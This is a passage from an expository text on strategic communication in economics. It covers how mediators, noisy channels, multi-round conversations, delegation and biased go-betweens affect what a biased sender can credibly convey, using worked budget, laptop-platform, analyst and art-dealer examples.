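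This arrangement would not work with a more reliable pigeon. If the pigeon arrived 60% of the time, the receiver would put the probability of A at only 2/7 when no pigeon came, and he would choose Z. The sender in state B would then prefer to release the pigeon. The obedience constraint determines how much noise is needed here, because the receiver must stay unsure enough to choose Y, whereas the truthfulness constraint determined it in the recruiter example.

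The sender can't produce the noise herself. To do so with a reliable pigeon, she would have to keep it at home half the time in state A, and each time she would get 0 instead of 2. Blume, Lai and Lim (2024), in *Mediated Talk*, compare relying on a mediator to being able to commit to a randomised strategy. The sender may want her messages to be garbled on average, but when she sends one, she has a preference about whether it gets through.

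### Direct talk with a biased adviser

With only two states, the sender can lie in just one way, but in most real disputes she can exaggerate by degrees. Economists usually study this with the Crawford–Sobel model, introduced in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982).

Suppose a finance director (the receiver) sets the budget of a department whose head (the sender) knows what it needs. The need θ is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, in millions of pounds. The director's payoff from a budget a is −(a − θ)². The head's payoff is −(a − θ − b)², where b is her bias, so she always wants b more than the department needs. If b = 0.2, she wants £200,000 too much.

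If the director believed precise figures, a head whose department needed θ would ask for θ + b. Precise claims therefore can't be honest. Sobel and Crawford show that in equilibrium the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found errors in the proof that such equilibria exist, and repaired it.)

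When the director hears that θ lies in some interval, he chooses its midpoint. A head whose need is exactly on the boundary tᵢ between two intervals must be indifferent between the two midpoints, qᵢ and qᵢ₊₁. The budget she wants therefore lies halfway between them:

tᵢ + b = (qᵢ + qᵢ₊₁)/2

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The head is tempted to overstate her needs, so a high claim has to be vague enough that a head with lower needs doesn't want to make it.

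If there are N intervals and their lengths add up to 1, the lowest has length 1/N − 2b(N − 1), which is positive only if b < 1/(2N(N − 1)). Two intervals therefore require a bias below 1/4, three below 1/12 and four below 1/24 (Jain and Roy, 2026, *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice*). If the bias is above 1/4, the director learns nothing from a single message.

Within an interval of length ℓ, the director's expected squared error is ℓ²/12. Weighting each interval by its length gives his total loss:

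L = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what he would lose with N equal intervals, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal.

With b = 1/5, direct talk can at best split the range at 0.1. The director sets a budget of 0.05 below the split and 0.55 above it. A head who needs 0.1 wants 0.3, which is 0.25 away from both budgets. The director's loss is 1/48 + 0.04 = 0.0608, compared with 1/12 = 0.0833 if the head says nothing. The director learns little most of the time because the upper interval covers nine tenths of the range.

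The head also prefers more informative talk, on average. The director always sets the budget to the average need given what he has heard, so his errors average zero. His budgets are therefore b lower than the head wants on average, and her expected loss equals his plus b², however much he has learned. Before she learns θ, any reduction in his expected loss reduces hers by the same amount, so both prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. An equilibrium in which the director ignores everything she says also always exists.

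### A channel that makes mistakes

*Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) adds noise to this model. The sender chooses a message between 0 and 1. With some fixed probability, the channel replaces it with a random message, and the receiver can't tell whether this has happened.

Suppose b = 1/5 and the channel replaces one message in sixteen. Every head who needs more than 0.2 sends an agreed message, say 0.7. Heads who need less choose their messages at random from the whole range. If the director receives exactly 0.7, he can be sure that a head who needs more than 0.2 chose it, because the chance of drawing exactly 0.7 at random is zero. He therefore sets a budget of 0.6, the midpoint between 0.2 and 1. Any other message comes either from a head with low needs or from a head with high needs whose message the channel replaced.

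Blume and colleagues call this way of using messages front-loading. A mediator can achieve the same result more simply. She asks the head for θ. If the answer is below 0.2, she recommends 0.2. If it is above, she recommends 0.6 with probability 15/16 and 0.2 with probability 1/16.

The obedience constraint requires each recommendation to equal the average need of the departments that get it. A recommendation of 0.6 goes only to departments that need between 0.2 and 1, whose average is 0.6. A recommendation of 0.2 goes to all the departments that need less than 0.2, which are 20% of the total and need 0.1 on average. It also goes to one sixteenth of the others, which are 5% of the total and need 0.6 on average. The average need is therefore

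(0.20 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.6) / 0.25 = 0.2

so the director is willing to follow this recommendation too.

The truthfulness constraint holds because no head gains by lying. A head who needs exactly 0.2 wants 0.4, so budgets of 0.2 and 0.6 are equally good for her. A head who needs less prefers 0.2, and she gets it for certain by reporting honestly. A head who needs more prefers 0.6, and reporting honestly gives her the best available chance of it, even though the one-in-sixteen error lowers that chance.

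The director's loss is now 0.0533. If he could have the split at 0.2 without any noise, he would set budgets of 0.1 and 0.6 and lose only 0.0433. But then every head who needed more than 0.15 would prefer 0.6 to 0.1 and claim to be above the split. The noise itself adds 0.0100 to the director's loss, but it also raises the lower budget from 0.1 to 0.2, so heads who need less than 0.2 are willing to say so. Moving the split from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces his loss by 0.0175, so he does better than under direct talk by 0.0075.

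A useful mediator here sometimes reports high needs as low, but never low needs as high. If it sometimes reported low needs as high, the director would respond to a high report with a smaller budget. That budget would be closer to what a head near the split wants, so more heads would exaggerate. The pigeon's errors also run in only one direction, because it can get lost but can't arrive unless someone sends it.

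The head's average loss also falls by 0.0075, from 0.1008 to 0.0933, but she doesn't gain for every value of θ. A head who needs 0.35 wants 0.55, which is what she gets with direct talk. With the mediator, she gets 0.6 or occasionally 0.2. Heads who need between 0.175 and 0.55 do worse with the mediator, and all the others do better. Because both parties gain on average, they would agree to use the mediator before the head learned θ. Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues (2009), in *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, point out that if the head chose the rule after learning θ, her choice could itself reveal something about her type.

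### The best any mediator can do

A mediator could use more complex rules than noisy talk, such as recommending hundreds of different budgets or using a different lottery for each report. Goltsman and colleagues prove that no mediation rule can reduce the director's loss below b(1 − b)/3 when b is at most 1/2. With b = 1/5 this bound is 0.0533, which the simple rule above attains, so that rule is optimal.

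Their proof combines the two constraints. Let a be the mediator's recommendation, which may be random, and let ā(θ) be its average after a report of θ. Let U(θ) be the expected payoff of a head who needs θ. Her payoff is minus a squared distance, so U(θ) is at most zero, and it is zero only if she is certain to get exactly the budget she wants.

Under the obedience constraint, each recommendation is the average need of the departments that get it. The average recommendation is therefore 1/2, and the covariance between a and θ equals the variance of a. The director's loss is the variance of θ that remains once he has heard the recommendation:

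L = 1/12 − Var(a)

Now consider the truthfulness constraint. If θ rises slightly and the head keeps her report the same, her payoff changes at the rate 2(ā(θ) − θ − b). When honesty is optimal, she can't gain any more to first order by adjusting the report. Adding up these changes from 0 to θ gives

U(θ) = U(0) + ∫₀^θ 2(ā(t) − t − b) dt

Averaging this over all θ, and using what obedience implies about the mean and covariance of the recommendations, gives

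E[U] = U(0) + 1/6 − b − 2Var(a)

But the head's expected loss is always the director's loss plus b², so E[U] also equals −L − b². Setting the two expressions equal and replacing Var(a) with 1/12 − L leaves

L = [b(1 − b) − U(0)] / 3

Since U(0) can't be positive, L is at least b(1 − b)/3. A mediator achieves this minimum exactly when U(0) = 0, which means a head who needs nothing gets a budget of b for certain.

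Whether a rule is optimal depends on a single type, the lowest, even though that type almost never occurs. The truthfulness constraint fixes how each type's payoff differs from the lowest type's, given the average recommendations. The obedience constraint ties the average of those payoffs to the director's loss. Together they leave only the lowest type's payoff free. Goltsman and colleagues compare this with the revenue equivalence theorem for auctions, in which a seller's revenue depends only on who gets the object and on the lowest bidder type's payoff. Here the equivalent of who gets the object has no separate effect, so the director's loss depends only on the lowest type's payoff.

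The formula also applies to direct talk, because a mediator could reproduce the outcome of direct talk. With b = 1/5, a head who needs nothing wants 0.2 but gets 0.05 under direct talk. Her squared error is 0.0225, so the director's loss is (0.16 + 0.0225)/3 = 0.0608, as before. If nobody communicates, she gets 0.5, so her squared error is 0.09 and the director's loss is (0.16 + 0.09)/3 = 0.0833. Under the noisy rule, she gets exactly 0.2.

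This test makes other proposals easy to check. Any rule that satisfies both constraints and gives the lowest type her favourite budget is optimal, however complicated the rest of it is. There are usually many such rules, since a mediator can randomise between two of them.

### Why the mediator must add noise

A mediator who only relays reports or merges some of them always turns a given report into the same recommendation. The head could therefore bypass the mediator and give the director whichever recommendation she wanted him to hear. She would have the same choices as before, and the director would learn the same things from them. Since direct talk can achieve anything this mediator can, Goltsman and colleagues conclude that a mediator who only relays or censors has no value here.

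The argument assumes that talk is free. When messages are costly actions, such as studying for a degree or buying equipment, the sender can merge two messages herself only by taking the same action in both cases. Goltsman and colleagues also note that a censor may be useful when both parties have private information, since deciding what to withhold may require knowing both reports.

In the budget example, noise leads the director to believe that a head who needs 0.8 sometimes gets a budget of 0.2. Without that belief, he would respond to a low recommendation with 0.1. Neither party could create the belief alone, because a head who needs 0.8 would never knowingly ask for 0.2.

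For biases between 1/8 and 1/2, the general solution in Goltsman and colleagues' paper reduces to a rule with two recommendations. With probability (8b − 1)/(8(1 + b)), the mediator ignores the report and recommends b. Otherwise, she recommends b if the report is below (1 − 2b)/3 and (2 − b)/3 if it is above. With b = 0.3, she splits the range at 0.13, recommends 0.3 or 0.57, and ignores the report 13% of the time. The director's loss is 0.07, compared with 0.0833 under direct talk, which would convey nothing at this bias.

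When the bias is smaller, the mediator needs more recommendations. It divides the upper part of the range into several intervals, each with its own recommendation, and still recommends b some of the time, whatever the sender reports.

### Can a longer conversation replace the mediator?

The head and the director might also do better by talking for longer. *The art of conversation* (Krishna and Morgan, 2004) extends the Crawford–Sobel model to several rounds of communication. One of its equilibria has two rounds and works because the head doesn't know at first whether she will get to say more.

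Suppose b = 0.1. In the first round, the head says whether her department needs more or less than 0.2. At the same moment, the two of them hold a lottery. Each names a random whole number from 1 to 9, and they divide the sum by 9 and take the remainder. As long as one of them chooses at random, all nine remainders are equally likely, so the other can't influence the result. They agree in advance that four of the remainders mean the meeting has failed.

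If the head said "less than 0.2", the director sets a budget of 0.1 whether or not the meeting succeeded. If she said "more" and the meeting failed, they stop talking and he sets a budget of 0.6. If she said "more" and it succeeded, she also tells him whether the need is above or below 0.4, and he sets a budget of 0.7 if it is above and 0.3 if it is below.

A head who needs 0.2 wants 0.3. If she says "less", she gets 0.1, for a loss of 0.2² = 0.04. If she says "more", she gets 0.3 after a successful meeting but 0.6 after a failed one, for a loss of 0.3² = 0.09. Meetings fail four times in nine, so her expected loss is again 0.04. Heads with lower needs prefer to avoid the risk by saying "less", while heads with higher needs prefer to say "more". In the second round, a head who needs 0.4 wants 0.5, which is halfway between 0.3 and 0.7, so she also reports honestly.

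The director's loss is 0.0300, which equals b(1 − b)/3, the lowest loss any mediator could achieve. A single message would leave a loss of 0.0308. The lottery replaces the noise a mediator would add. Goltsman and colleagues show that this kind of equilibrium exists and is optimal whenever b is at most 1/8.

They also prove that no conversation with a fixed maximum length can match the best mediator when b is between 1/8 and 1/2. To match her, a conversation must always give a department that needs nothing a budget of b. The departments that get this budget must then be exactly those that need between 0 and 2b, because their average need has to be b.

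With b = 0.2, every department that needed less than 0.4 would therefore get 0.2. But a head who needed slightly less than 0.4 would want almost 0.6. By pretending to need more than 0.4, she could guarantee herself a budget between 0.4 and 0.7, which is much closer to what she wants, so she would lie and the arrangement would collapse. In general, a head who needs slightly less than 2b wants almost 3b. She will accept a budget of b only if the average need above 2b, which is (1 + 2b)/2, is at least as far from 3b as b is. This gives (1 + 2b)/2 − 3b ≥ 2b, or b ≤ 1/8.

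The mediator avoids the problem by sometimes recommending 0.2 for departments with high needs. This raises the average need behind that recommendation, so the low group can end at 0.2 instead of 0.4. In a conversation, the head of a high-need department would know she was being sent towards the low budget and would speak up.

A conversation can still be better than a single message at larger biases. Krishna and Morgan found another kind of equilibrium that conveys some information up to b = 1/√8, or about 0.35, whereas a single message becomes useless at 1/4. Goltsman and colleagues knew of no informative conversation above 1/√8. They suspected, but could not prove, that even conversations of unlimited length could not match a mediator above 1/8.

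### Giving the decision away

The director could do much better if he were able to bind himself to a decision. Goltsman and colleagues call this arbitration, in which a third party hears the head's report and imposes a budget. When b is at most 1/2, the best arbitration rule lets the head choose any budget up to 1 − b, which is the same as delegating the decision to her with a spending limit.

With b = 1/5, the cap is 0.8. Heads who need less than 0.6 take 0.2 too much, and the rest take 0.8. In general, the director loses b² on each of the first group, who make up 1 − 2b of the total. The second group's needs run from 1 − 2b to 1, with the cap exactly in the middle, so they add (2b)³/12. His loss is therefore

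b²(1 − 2b) + (2b)³/12 = b² − (4/3)b³

which is 0.0293 when b = 1/5. A mediator can't copy this rule. If she recommended a budget of 0.5, the director would infer that the department needed 0.3 and would set that budget instead.

An arbitrator should also not add noise to discourage exaggeration. Suppose he lowered the average budget by a small amount δ for all needs between 0 and x. To stop heads from claiming more, he would have to make the budget riskier as the report rose, and heads with needs above x would have to bear at least as much risk as those at x. The director would gain (2b − δ)δx from the lower budgets and lose at least (2 − x)δx from the extra variance. The loss is always larger because 2b is at most 1 and x is less than 1.

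For b = 1/5, the arrangements compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Director's loss | Head's average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0.0833 | 0.1233 |
| One round of direct talk | 0.0608 | 0.1008 |
| Best mediator | 0.0533 | 0.0933 |
| Delegation with a cap of 0.8 | 0.0293 | 0.0213 |
| Honest reports, if the head could commit to them | 0 | 0.0400 |

In every row except delegation, the head's loss is the director's plus 0.04. In the bottom row, the head commits, before she learns the need, to report it exactly. Her loss is then less than half of what it is with the best mediator, even though she never gets the extra money she wants. Without commitment, she doesn't get it on average either, because the director expects her to exaggerate and discounts her claims.

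### How the gain depends on the bias

The mediator's advantage over direct talk varies a great deal with the size of the conflict. These are the director's losses for several biases:

| Bias b | One round of direct talk | Best mediator | Capped delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.0159 | 0.0158 | 0.0023 |
| 0.1 | 0.0308 | 0.0300 | 0.0087 |
| 0.125 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 | 0.0130 |
| 0.2 | 0.0608 | 0.0533 | 0.0293 |
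| 0.25 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 | 0.0417 |
| 0.3 | 0.0833 | 0.0700 | 0.0540 |
| 0.4 | 0.0833 | 0.0800 | 0.0747 |
| 0.5 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 | 0.0833 |

Jain and Roy give a formula for the gap between direct and mediated talk. If the best direct equilibrium has N intervals, the director's extra loss without a mediator is

(2N²b − 1)² / (12N²)

for biases up to 1/2. This is one third of the loss suffered by the lowest type under direct talk, as the earlier formula for L requires. With b = 1/5 and N = 2, it gives 0.36/48 = 0.0075.

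The gap disappears when b = 1/(2N²), that is, at 1/2, 1/8, 1/18 and so on. At b = 1/8, direct talk splits the range at 1/4, so the lowest type gets a budget of 1/8, exactly what she wants. Between these values of b, the director would like the lowest interval to be slightly longer or shorter. Changing the number of intervals is too coarse an adjustment, but the mediator can make a finer one by adding noise.

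The gain is largest when the bias b is 1/4, where direct talk has just become useless and the mediator reduces the loss by a quarter. When b is below 1/12, she never reduces it by more than about 8%. A mediator is therefore most useful when the conflict is moderate, since parties who nearly agree can talk directly. If b is 1/2 or more, even a head who needs nothing wants a budget of at least 0.5, the amount the director would choose without any information. Goltsman and colleagues show that even a binding arbitrator can then do no better than setting a budget of 0.5 every time.

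These thresholds come from a model with a uniform state and squared losses. Goltsman and colleagues extend some of their mediation results to a wider class of distributions, but a mediator can be much more useful, or of no use at all, under other preferences.

### When the size of the conflict is uncertain

Jain and Roy use the gap formula to study a different disclosure decision. In their model, a company's headquarters chooses how much capacity to build, and a regional manager knows the local conditions. The manager's bias depends on future demand, because she wants to expand by more than headquarters does when demand is strong. Neither side knows demand yet, but headquarters can commission a public study of it before the manager gives her advice.

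If communication goes through the best mediator, headquarters should publish everything about the size of the conflict, b. The mediated loss, b(1 − b)/3, rises quickly at first and then levels off, so headquarters expects to lose less from a lottery between a small and a large conflict than from a medium conflict for certain. A fully revealing study creates the widest possible lottery.

With direct talk, a vaguer study can be better. In Jain and Roy's main example, the bias is 0.0249 if demand is weak and 0.26 if it is strong, with an average of 0.08. A fully revealing study would let the manager send five messages after news of weak demand but no useful message after news of strong demand. The best study leaves some doubt about demand after either of its two reports. After one report, the expected bias is about 0.027, which allows four messages. After the other, it is about 0.146, which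 allows two.

Headquarters' total loss from poor advice and poor demand forecasts is 0.0273 without a study, 0.0259 with a fully revealing study and 0.0243 with the best study. The best study is vaguer than the fully revealing one, which makes forecasts worse by 0.0006 but improves the manager's advice by 0.0022. If headquarters can keep the raw data and show the manager only a summary, it loses no forecast accuracy, because the manager's willingness to talk depends on the bias implied by the public report, regardless of what headquarters knows privately.

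## Which conflicts can a mediator ease, and must the mediator be neutral?

The mediator in the budget example could sort department heads because those with greater needs wanted bigger budgets. But many senders want the same thing whatever they know. A seller wants sales, and a lobbyist wants a favourable policy. Economists say such senders have transparent motives. When applicants of this kind could lie without penalty, the recruiter was no use to the employer, who had only two options. A mediator can sometimes help when there are more than two possible outcomes.

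*The Bounds of Mediated Communication* (Corrao and Dai, 2026) illustrates this with an online platform. Suppose a seller lists a laptop that suits either designers or gamers, and only she knows which. There are three buyers, two designers and one gamer, who see the same information. A buyer values the laptop at 1 if it suits them and 0 otherwise, and the price is 1/3. Let μ be the probability the buyers assign to the laptop suiting gamers. The gamer buys if μ is at least 1/3, and the designers buy if μ is at most 2/3. The seller therefore makes two sales when μ is below 1/3, three when it is between 1/3 and 2/3, and one when it is above 2/3.

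Suppose the prior is 1/4. If the seller talks to the buyers directly, she makes two sales on average. She would like to raise μ to 1/3, but if a message did that, she would send it whatever the laptop was like, so buyers would learn nothing from it.

Now suppose the platform asks her which laptop it is and publishes one of three labels. If she reports a designer's laptop, the platform publishes "for designers" or "for anyone" with equal probability. If she reports a gaming laptop, it publishes "for anyone" with probability 3/4 and "for gamers" with probability 1/4. After "for anyone", μ is (1/4 × 3/4) / (1/4 × 3/4 + 3/4 × 1/2) = 1/3, so all three buy. Either report brings her 2.5 sales on average: 1/2 × 2 + 1/2 × 3 for a designer's laptop, and 3/4 × 3 + 1/4 × 1 for a gaming laptop. So she has no reason to lie, and she sells more than she could alone.

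### A test for transparent motives

Under direct talk, every message that such a sender uses must give her the same payoff. With a mediator, only her average payoff has to be the same for each report. Corrao and Dai show that this holds exactly when the sender's payoff has zero covariance with the receiver's belief across the mediator's messages. If sales tended to be higher when buyers thought the laptop was for gamers, the seller would always report a gaming laptop.

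In the example, "for anyone" appears with probability 9/16, leads to one more sale than direct talk, and moves the belief up by 1/12. "For gamers" appears with probability 1/16, leads to one fewer sale, and moves the belief up by 3/4. Their effects on the covariance cancel, since 9/16 × 1/12 = 1/16 × 3/4. Because "for gamers" moves the belief nine times as far, the platform needs to use it only one ninth as often. The seller therefore gains 9/16 − 1/16 = 1/2 of a sale on average.

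This leads to Corrao and Dai's test of whether cheap talk is "directionally improvable" at the prior. It is if, as beliefs move away from the prior in a straight line, the sender's direct-talk payoff rises above its level at the prior and then, farther along the same line, falls below it. The higher payoffs supply the gain, and the lower payoffs keep the sender honest. Because the lower payoffs are farther from the prior, the loss they impose is smaller than the gain. When the receiver has finitely many actions, mediation helps the sender at almost every prior that passes this test and at almost none that fails it.

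From a prior of 1/4, as the buyer's belief moves towards "for gamers", sales rise from two to three and then fall to one. From a prior of 3/4, sales start at one. As the belief moves towards "for designers", they rise to three and then fall to two, but never drop below the starting level, so no mediator can help the seller at that prior.

Corrao and Dai apply the test to a lobbyist who always prefers higher-numbered policies. The policymaker wants the policy that fits the facts and keeps the status quo when unsure. Mediation helps the lobbyist unless the policymaker's initial belief is an average of beliefs that would each justify one of the lobbyist's two favourite policies. The more a badly fitting policy hurts the policymaker, the surer the policymaker must be before acting, and the more often an intermediary helps the lobbyist.

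If the platform could inspect the laptop, it could do even better for the seller by publishing "for anyone" for every gaming laptop and two thirds of designers' laptops, which would bring 2.75 sales on average. Corrao and Dai prove that with transparent motives, a mediator who relies on reports never matches one who can verify them, unless direct talk already does. If sales vary under a mediated rule, a new rule can make each outcome more or less likely in proportion to how far its sales are above or below the average. Sales and beliefs are uncorrelated under the original rule, so the average belief stays at the prior. A platform that could verify the facts could therefore use the new rule, and the seller would sell more.

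### Whose mediator?

The platform's rule maximises sales, unlike the rules in the budget example, which minimised the director's loss. The buyers' total surplus at a prior of 1/4 follows from the same numbers:

| Arrangement | Average sales | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|
| No information | 2 | 0.83 |
| Direct talk, best equilibrium for buyers | 2 | 0.96 |
| Platform relying on reports | 2.5 | 0.92 |
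| Platform verifying the facts | 2.75 | 0.83 |
| Buyers know the truth | 1.75 | 1.17 |

Buyers gain from the platform if they would otherwise learn nothing, and they do better when it can't check the seller's reports. But they do better still in one direct-talk equilibrium, where the seller always describes a gaming laptop correctly and describes a designer's laptop as a gaming laptop one time in six. After hearing "gaming", the designers are indifferent and each buys half the time, so either message brings two sales. Corrao and Dai find that the platform is better for buyers than every direct-talk equilibrium only when the prior is below 1/6.

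They also identify a class of games in which the receiver always shares the gain. An innovator offers a firm a bundle of projects, and the firm accepts if the bundle is worth more than an outside option that only the firm knows. If the distribution of the outside option is log-concave, a common assumption, the firm's expected payoff is an increasing, convex function of the probability that it accepts. With direct talk, that probability is the same after every message. A useful mediator raises its average and makes it vary, and both changes benefit the firm.

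When the sender's aims do depend on the state, the receiver may lose. Salamanca Lugo (2016), in *The Value of Mediated Communication*, gives the example of a financial analyst who knows whether markets are favourable and advises an investor. The analyst profits most from the second of three portfolios, here called the house portfolio. In each cell, the analyst's payoff comes first:

| Market | Growth | House | Cash |
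|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | 1, 3 | 3, 1 | −5, −3 |
| Unfavourable | −1, −3 | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Suppose markets are favourable with probability 0.1. The analyst can then simply tell the truth, and the investor chooses growth or cash accordingly. Neither type of analyst would want to send the other type's message. The analyst's expected payoff is 0.1 and the investor's is 0.3.

In a favourable market, the best mediator for the analyst recommends growth 53% of the time and the house portfolio the rest of the time. In an unfavourable market, it recommends the house portfolio 21% of the time and cash the rest of the time. The analyst's expected payoff rises to 0.57 and the investor's falls to 0.02. If the mediator could verify the state of the market, the analyst would get 1.1 and the investor would get −0.3, the same as with no advice.

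Salamanca Lugo's method explains why the mediator recommends growth at all, given that the analyst always prefers the house portfolio. Each truthfulness constraint has a shadow price γ, the amount by which the sender's best payoff would rise if the constraint were slightly looser. Here the only binding constraint stops an analyst in an unfavourable market from claiming that it is favourable. The analyst's "virtual" payoff from a portfolio in a favourable market is

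actual payoff − (γ/p) × payoff from the same portfolio in an unfavourable market

where p is the probability of a favourable market. With p = 0.1, γ is 0.47. The house portfolio, which is really worth 3, has a virtual value of −6.5 because it would tempt a liar. Growth is really worth 1 but has a virtual value of 5.7, because a liar would hate it. Salamanca Lugo proves that the sender's best mediated payoff equals what she could get by persuasion, with no truthfulness constraints, if her payoffs were the virtual ones at the right shadow prices.

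The example needs three messages for two states, whereas persuasion never needs more messages than states. The extra message makes the others credible. The published version, *The value of mediated communication* (Salamanca, 2021), bounds the number of messages the best mediator needs. With transparent motives and n states, Corrao and Dai put the limit at 2n − 1.

Even among rules that are equally good for the sender, the receiver's payoff can differ. Salamanca Lugo also analyses a game by Forges with two equally likely types, H and L:

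| Type | j₁ | j₂ | j₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 6, 0 | 0, 4 | 4, 6 |
| L | 0, 6 | 6, 4 | 4, 0 |

Without a mediator, the receiver chooses j₂, so the sender gets 3 and the receiver 4. A mediator who recommends j₃ to two thirds of H types and one third of L types, and j₂ otherwise, raises the sender's payoff to 4, the most she could get if she could commit. The receiver still gets 4. The mediator could instead err in only one direction, like the carrier pigeon, by recommending j₃ to half of the H types and none of the L types. The sender would still get 4, but the receiver would get 4.5.

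### When the receiver has two actions

If sending a message doesn't itself affect payoffs and the receiver only chooses whether to act, a mediator can't improve on direct talk for either party. Every sender type that wants action will send the report that makes it most likely, with probability h, and every type that doesn't will send the report that makes it least likely, with probability l. Let D₁ be the receiver's total expected gain from acting when the sender wants action, and D₀ the corresponding gain when the sender doesn't.

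If D₁ is positive and D₀ is negative, the sender can state her preference and the receiver will follow it. No mediator could improve on that for either of them. In all other cases, the receiver obeys a recommendation to act only if hD₁ + lD₀ ≥ 0, and a recommendation not to act only if (1 − h)D₁ + (1 − l)D₀ ≤ 0. Since h is at least l, both conditions can hold only if h = l, in which case the recommendation is uninformative.

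An outsider may gain from mediation even when the two parties' interests agree. Suppose an installer and a householder both gain 1 from solar panels on a suitable roof and both lose 2 from panels on an unsuitable one. Half of roofs are suitable. If they talk directly, the installer tells the truth and half of the houses get panels. A mediator could instead recommend panels for every suitable roof and half of the unsuitable ones. Householders would be just willing to comply, because their expected gain of 1/2 would equal their expected loss of 1/4 × 2. Three quarters of houses would then have panels, which would please a climate agency. But the installer and the householder would each lose the expected gain of 1/2 that they get from talking directly.

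The recruiter and the middle manager did help a receiver with two actions, because their senders' messages were costly. With costly messages, types who all want the same action can get it with different probabilities, which is impossible when talk is free. The result doesn't apply to the laptop example either, because the seller's payoff depends on how many buyers purchase, even though each buyer has only two actions. Likewise, the innovator doesn't know the firm's outside option, so his chance of acceptance can take many values.

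### Telling the sender less

A mediator doesn't help in a two-action game of cheap talk, but limiting what the sender knows can. *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions* (Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz, 2024) gives the example of an art dealer whose piece is equally likely to be an original, a good fake or an obvious fake. A collector gains 1 from buying an original and loses 5 from buying any fake. The dealer gains 1 from selling an original or a good fake, but loses 5 from selling an obvious fake because it would ruin her reputation.

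If the dealer can tell originals, good fakes and bad fakes apart, she will recommend both originals and good fakes, so the collector never buys and both get 0. Suppose instead that she can tell whether a piece is fake but not how good a fake it is. Selling a fake now gives her (1 − 5)/2 = −2 on average, so she doesn't want to sell one. She tells the truth, the collector buys only originals, and each has an expected payoff of 1/3.

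The dealer would prefer a slightly different filter, which also labels one in five good fakes as originals for her. Her expected payoff is then 0.4, while the collector breaks even. Arieli and colleagues prove that in two-action games, a filter that makes the sender better off than full knowledge never makes the receiver worse off.

They also give an algorithm that finds the best filter for k states in time proportional to k log k. The filter needs only two signals, one for each action. The receiver would like each signal to cover exactly the states in which she wants that action. If the sender would then refuse to pass a signal on honestly, the designer has to reassign some of the states on which the sender and receiver disagree. It makes sense to start with the states whose reassignment hurts the receiver least relative to how much it reduces the sender's temptation to lie, which requires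 sorting them. With two senders, finding the receiver's best filter becomes a linear program with k variables and 2k + 2 constraints. With three or more equally informed senders, she doesn't need a filter, because she can follow the majority and no sender can gain by lying alone.

Arieli and colleagues report a related result by Ichihashi (2019) for senders who can commit to what they disclose. A receiver who restricts such a sender's information can get the same payoff as in a "flipped" game, where the receiver supplies the information and the sender decides. In the flipped version of the art example, the collector would choose what the dealer learns, and the dealer would choose whether to sell. The collector would let the dealer learn only whether the piece was an original, and would again get 1/3.

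*A More Informed Sender Benefits the Receiver* (Whitmeyer, 2023) proves that the receiver never loses when a sender with transparent motives becomes better informed, which may seem to conflict with these results. The short proof uses the fact that such a sender is indifferent between all the messages he uses in equilibrium. If he learns more, he is therefore willing to randomise in a way that reproduces what he would have said when he knew less, so the receiver can still get everything she could before. This remains true if she can commit to garbling his messages or to a decision rule.

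The art dealer's motives aren't transparent, because she wants to sell good fakes but not obvious ones. Keeping her ignorant helps the collector because it averages these two aims into one that he shares. If she had no reputation to lose and gained 1 from every sale, there would be nothing to average, and her ignorance could not help him. Whitmeyer notes that even a sender with transparent motives may himself lose from knowing more.

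### Go-betweens with their own agenda

The mediators so far have followed a fixed rule. Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, considers mediators who design the rule to favour one side, as the analyst's mediator did. A mediator may also have no rule and decide case by case what to pass on, according to her own preferences. Ivanov (2010), in *Communication via a strategic mediator*, shows that such a mediator, if suitably biased, can be as good for the receiver as the best neutral mediator, whatever the sender's bias.

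In the budget example with b = 0.2, the neutral mediator recommended 0.2 for needs below 0.2 and 0.6 for the rest, apart from a one-in-sixteen error. A thrifty controller who wants every budget to be 0.2 less than the department needs could replace her. When the controller hears that a department needs more than 0.2, its average need is 0.6, so she would like a budget of 0.4. That is halfway between 0.2 and 0.6, so she is indifferent between them and willing to report "low" one time in sixteen. When she hears that the need is below 0.2, she strictly prefers the lower budget. The director and the head behave as before, and the director's loss is again 0.0533.

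The controller can help even if her thrift isn't ideal. If she wants 0.19 less than the department needs, there is a similar equilibrium with a split at 0.22 and budgets of 0.23 and 0.61, and the director's loss is 0.0536. Equilibria of this form improve on direct talk whenever her thrift is between 0.15 and 0.25. If the head's bias b is between 1/8 and 1/2, the ideal thrift is (1 − 2b)/3, so the controller should be less thrifty when the head is more biased.

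The controller's bias is opposite to the head's. Mechtenberg and Münster (2012) explain in *A strategic mediator who is biased in the same direction* that Ivanov also finds that a mediator does not help if she is unbiased or is biased in the same direction as the sender but less strongly. A controller of either kind would never want to understate a high need.

Mechtenberg and Münster show that a go-between who may be more biased than the sender can help. In their model, the state is 0, 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and only the go-between knows whether he is unbiased or wants much higher actions than the receiver does. In one example, the sender has a bias of 0.6, and the go-between is unbiased with probability 0.9 and otherwise has a bias of 1. If the sender talks directly to the receiver, the receiver can at best learn whether the state is 0, and her loss is 0.5.

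With the go-between, the sender reports states 0 and 1 honestly and reports "2 or 3" for the other two. An unbiased go-between passes on her report, while a biased one changes 0 to 1 and 1 to "2 or 3". The receiver responds to the three messages with actions of 0, 0.9 and 2.43. A sender in state 0 wants 0.6 and would be tempted to claim 1 to get 0.9. But she tells the truth because there is a one-in-ten chance that the go-between is biased and would exaggerate her claim further, producing 2.43. The receiver's loss falls to 0.20. Mechtenberg and Münster find that using such a go-between works only if direct talk already conveys something.

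The noise here comes from uncertainty about the intermediary's preferences, whereas the thrifty controller has to randomise. Randomisation also matters in long chains of command. Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013), in *Hierarchical cheap talk*, study messages that pass through several self-interested intermediaries before reaching the decision-maker. If nobody randomises, the chain can't improve on direct talk, greater bias in any intermediary can only reduce the information that gets through, and the order of the intermediaries doesn't matter. Each of these results can fail in equilibria where people do randomise.

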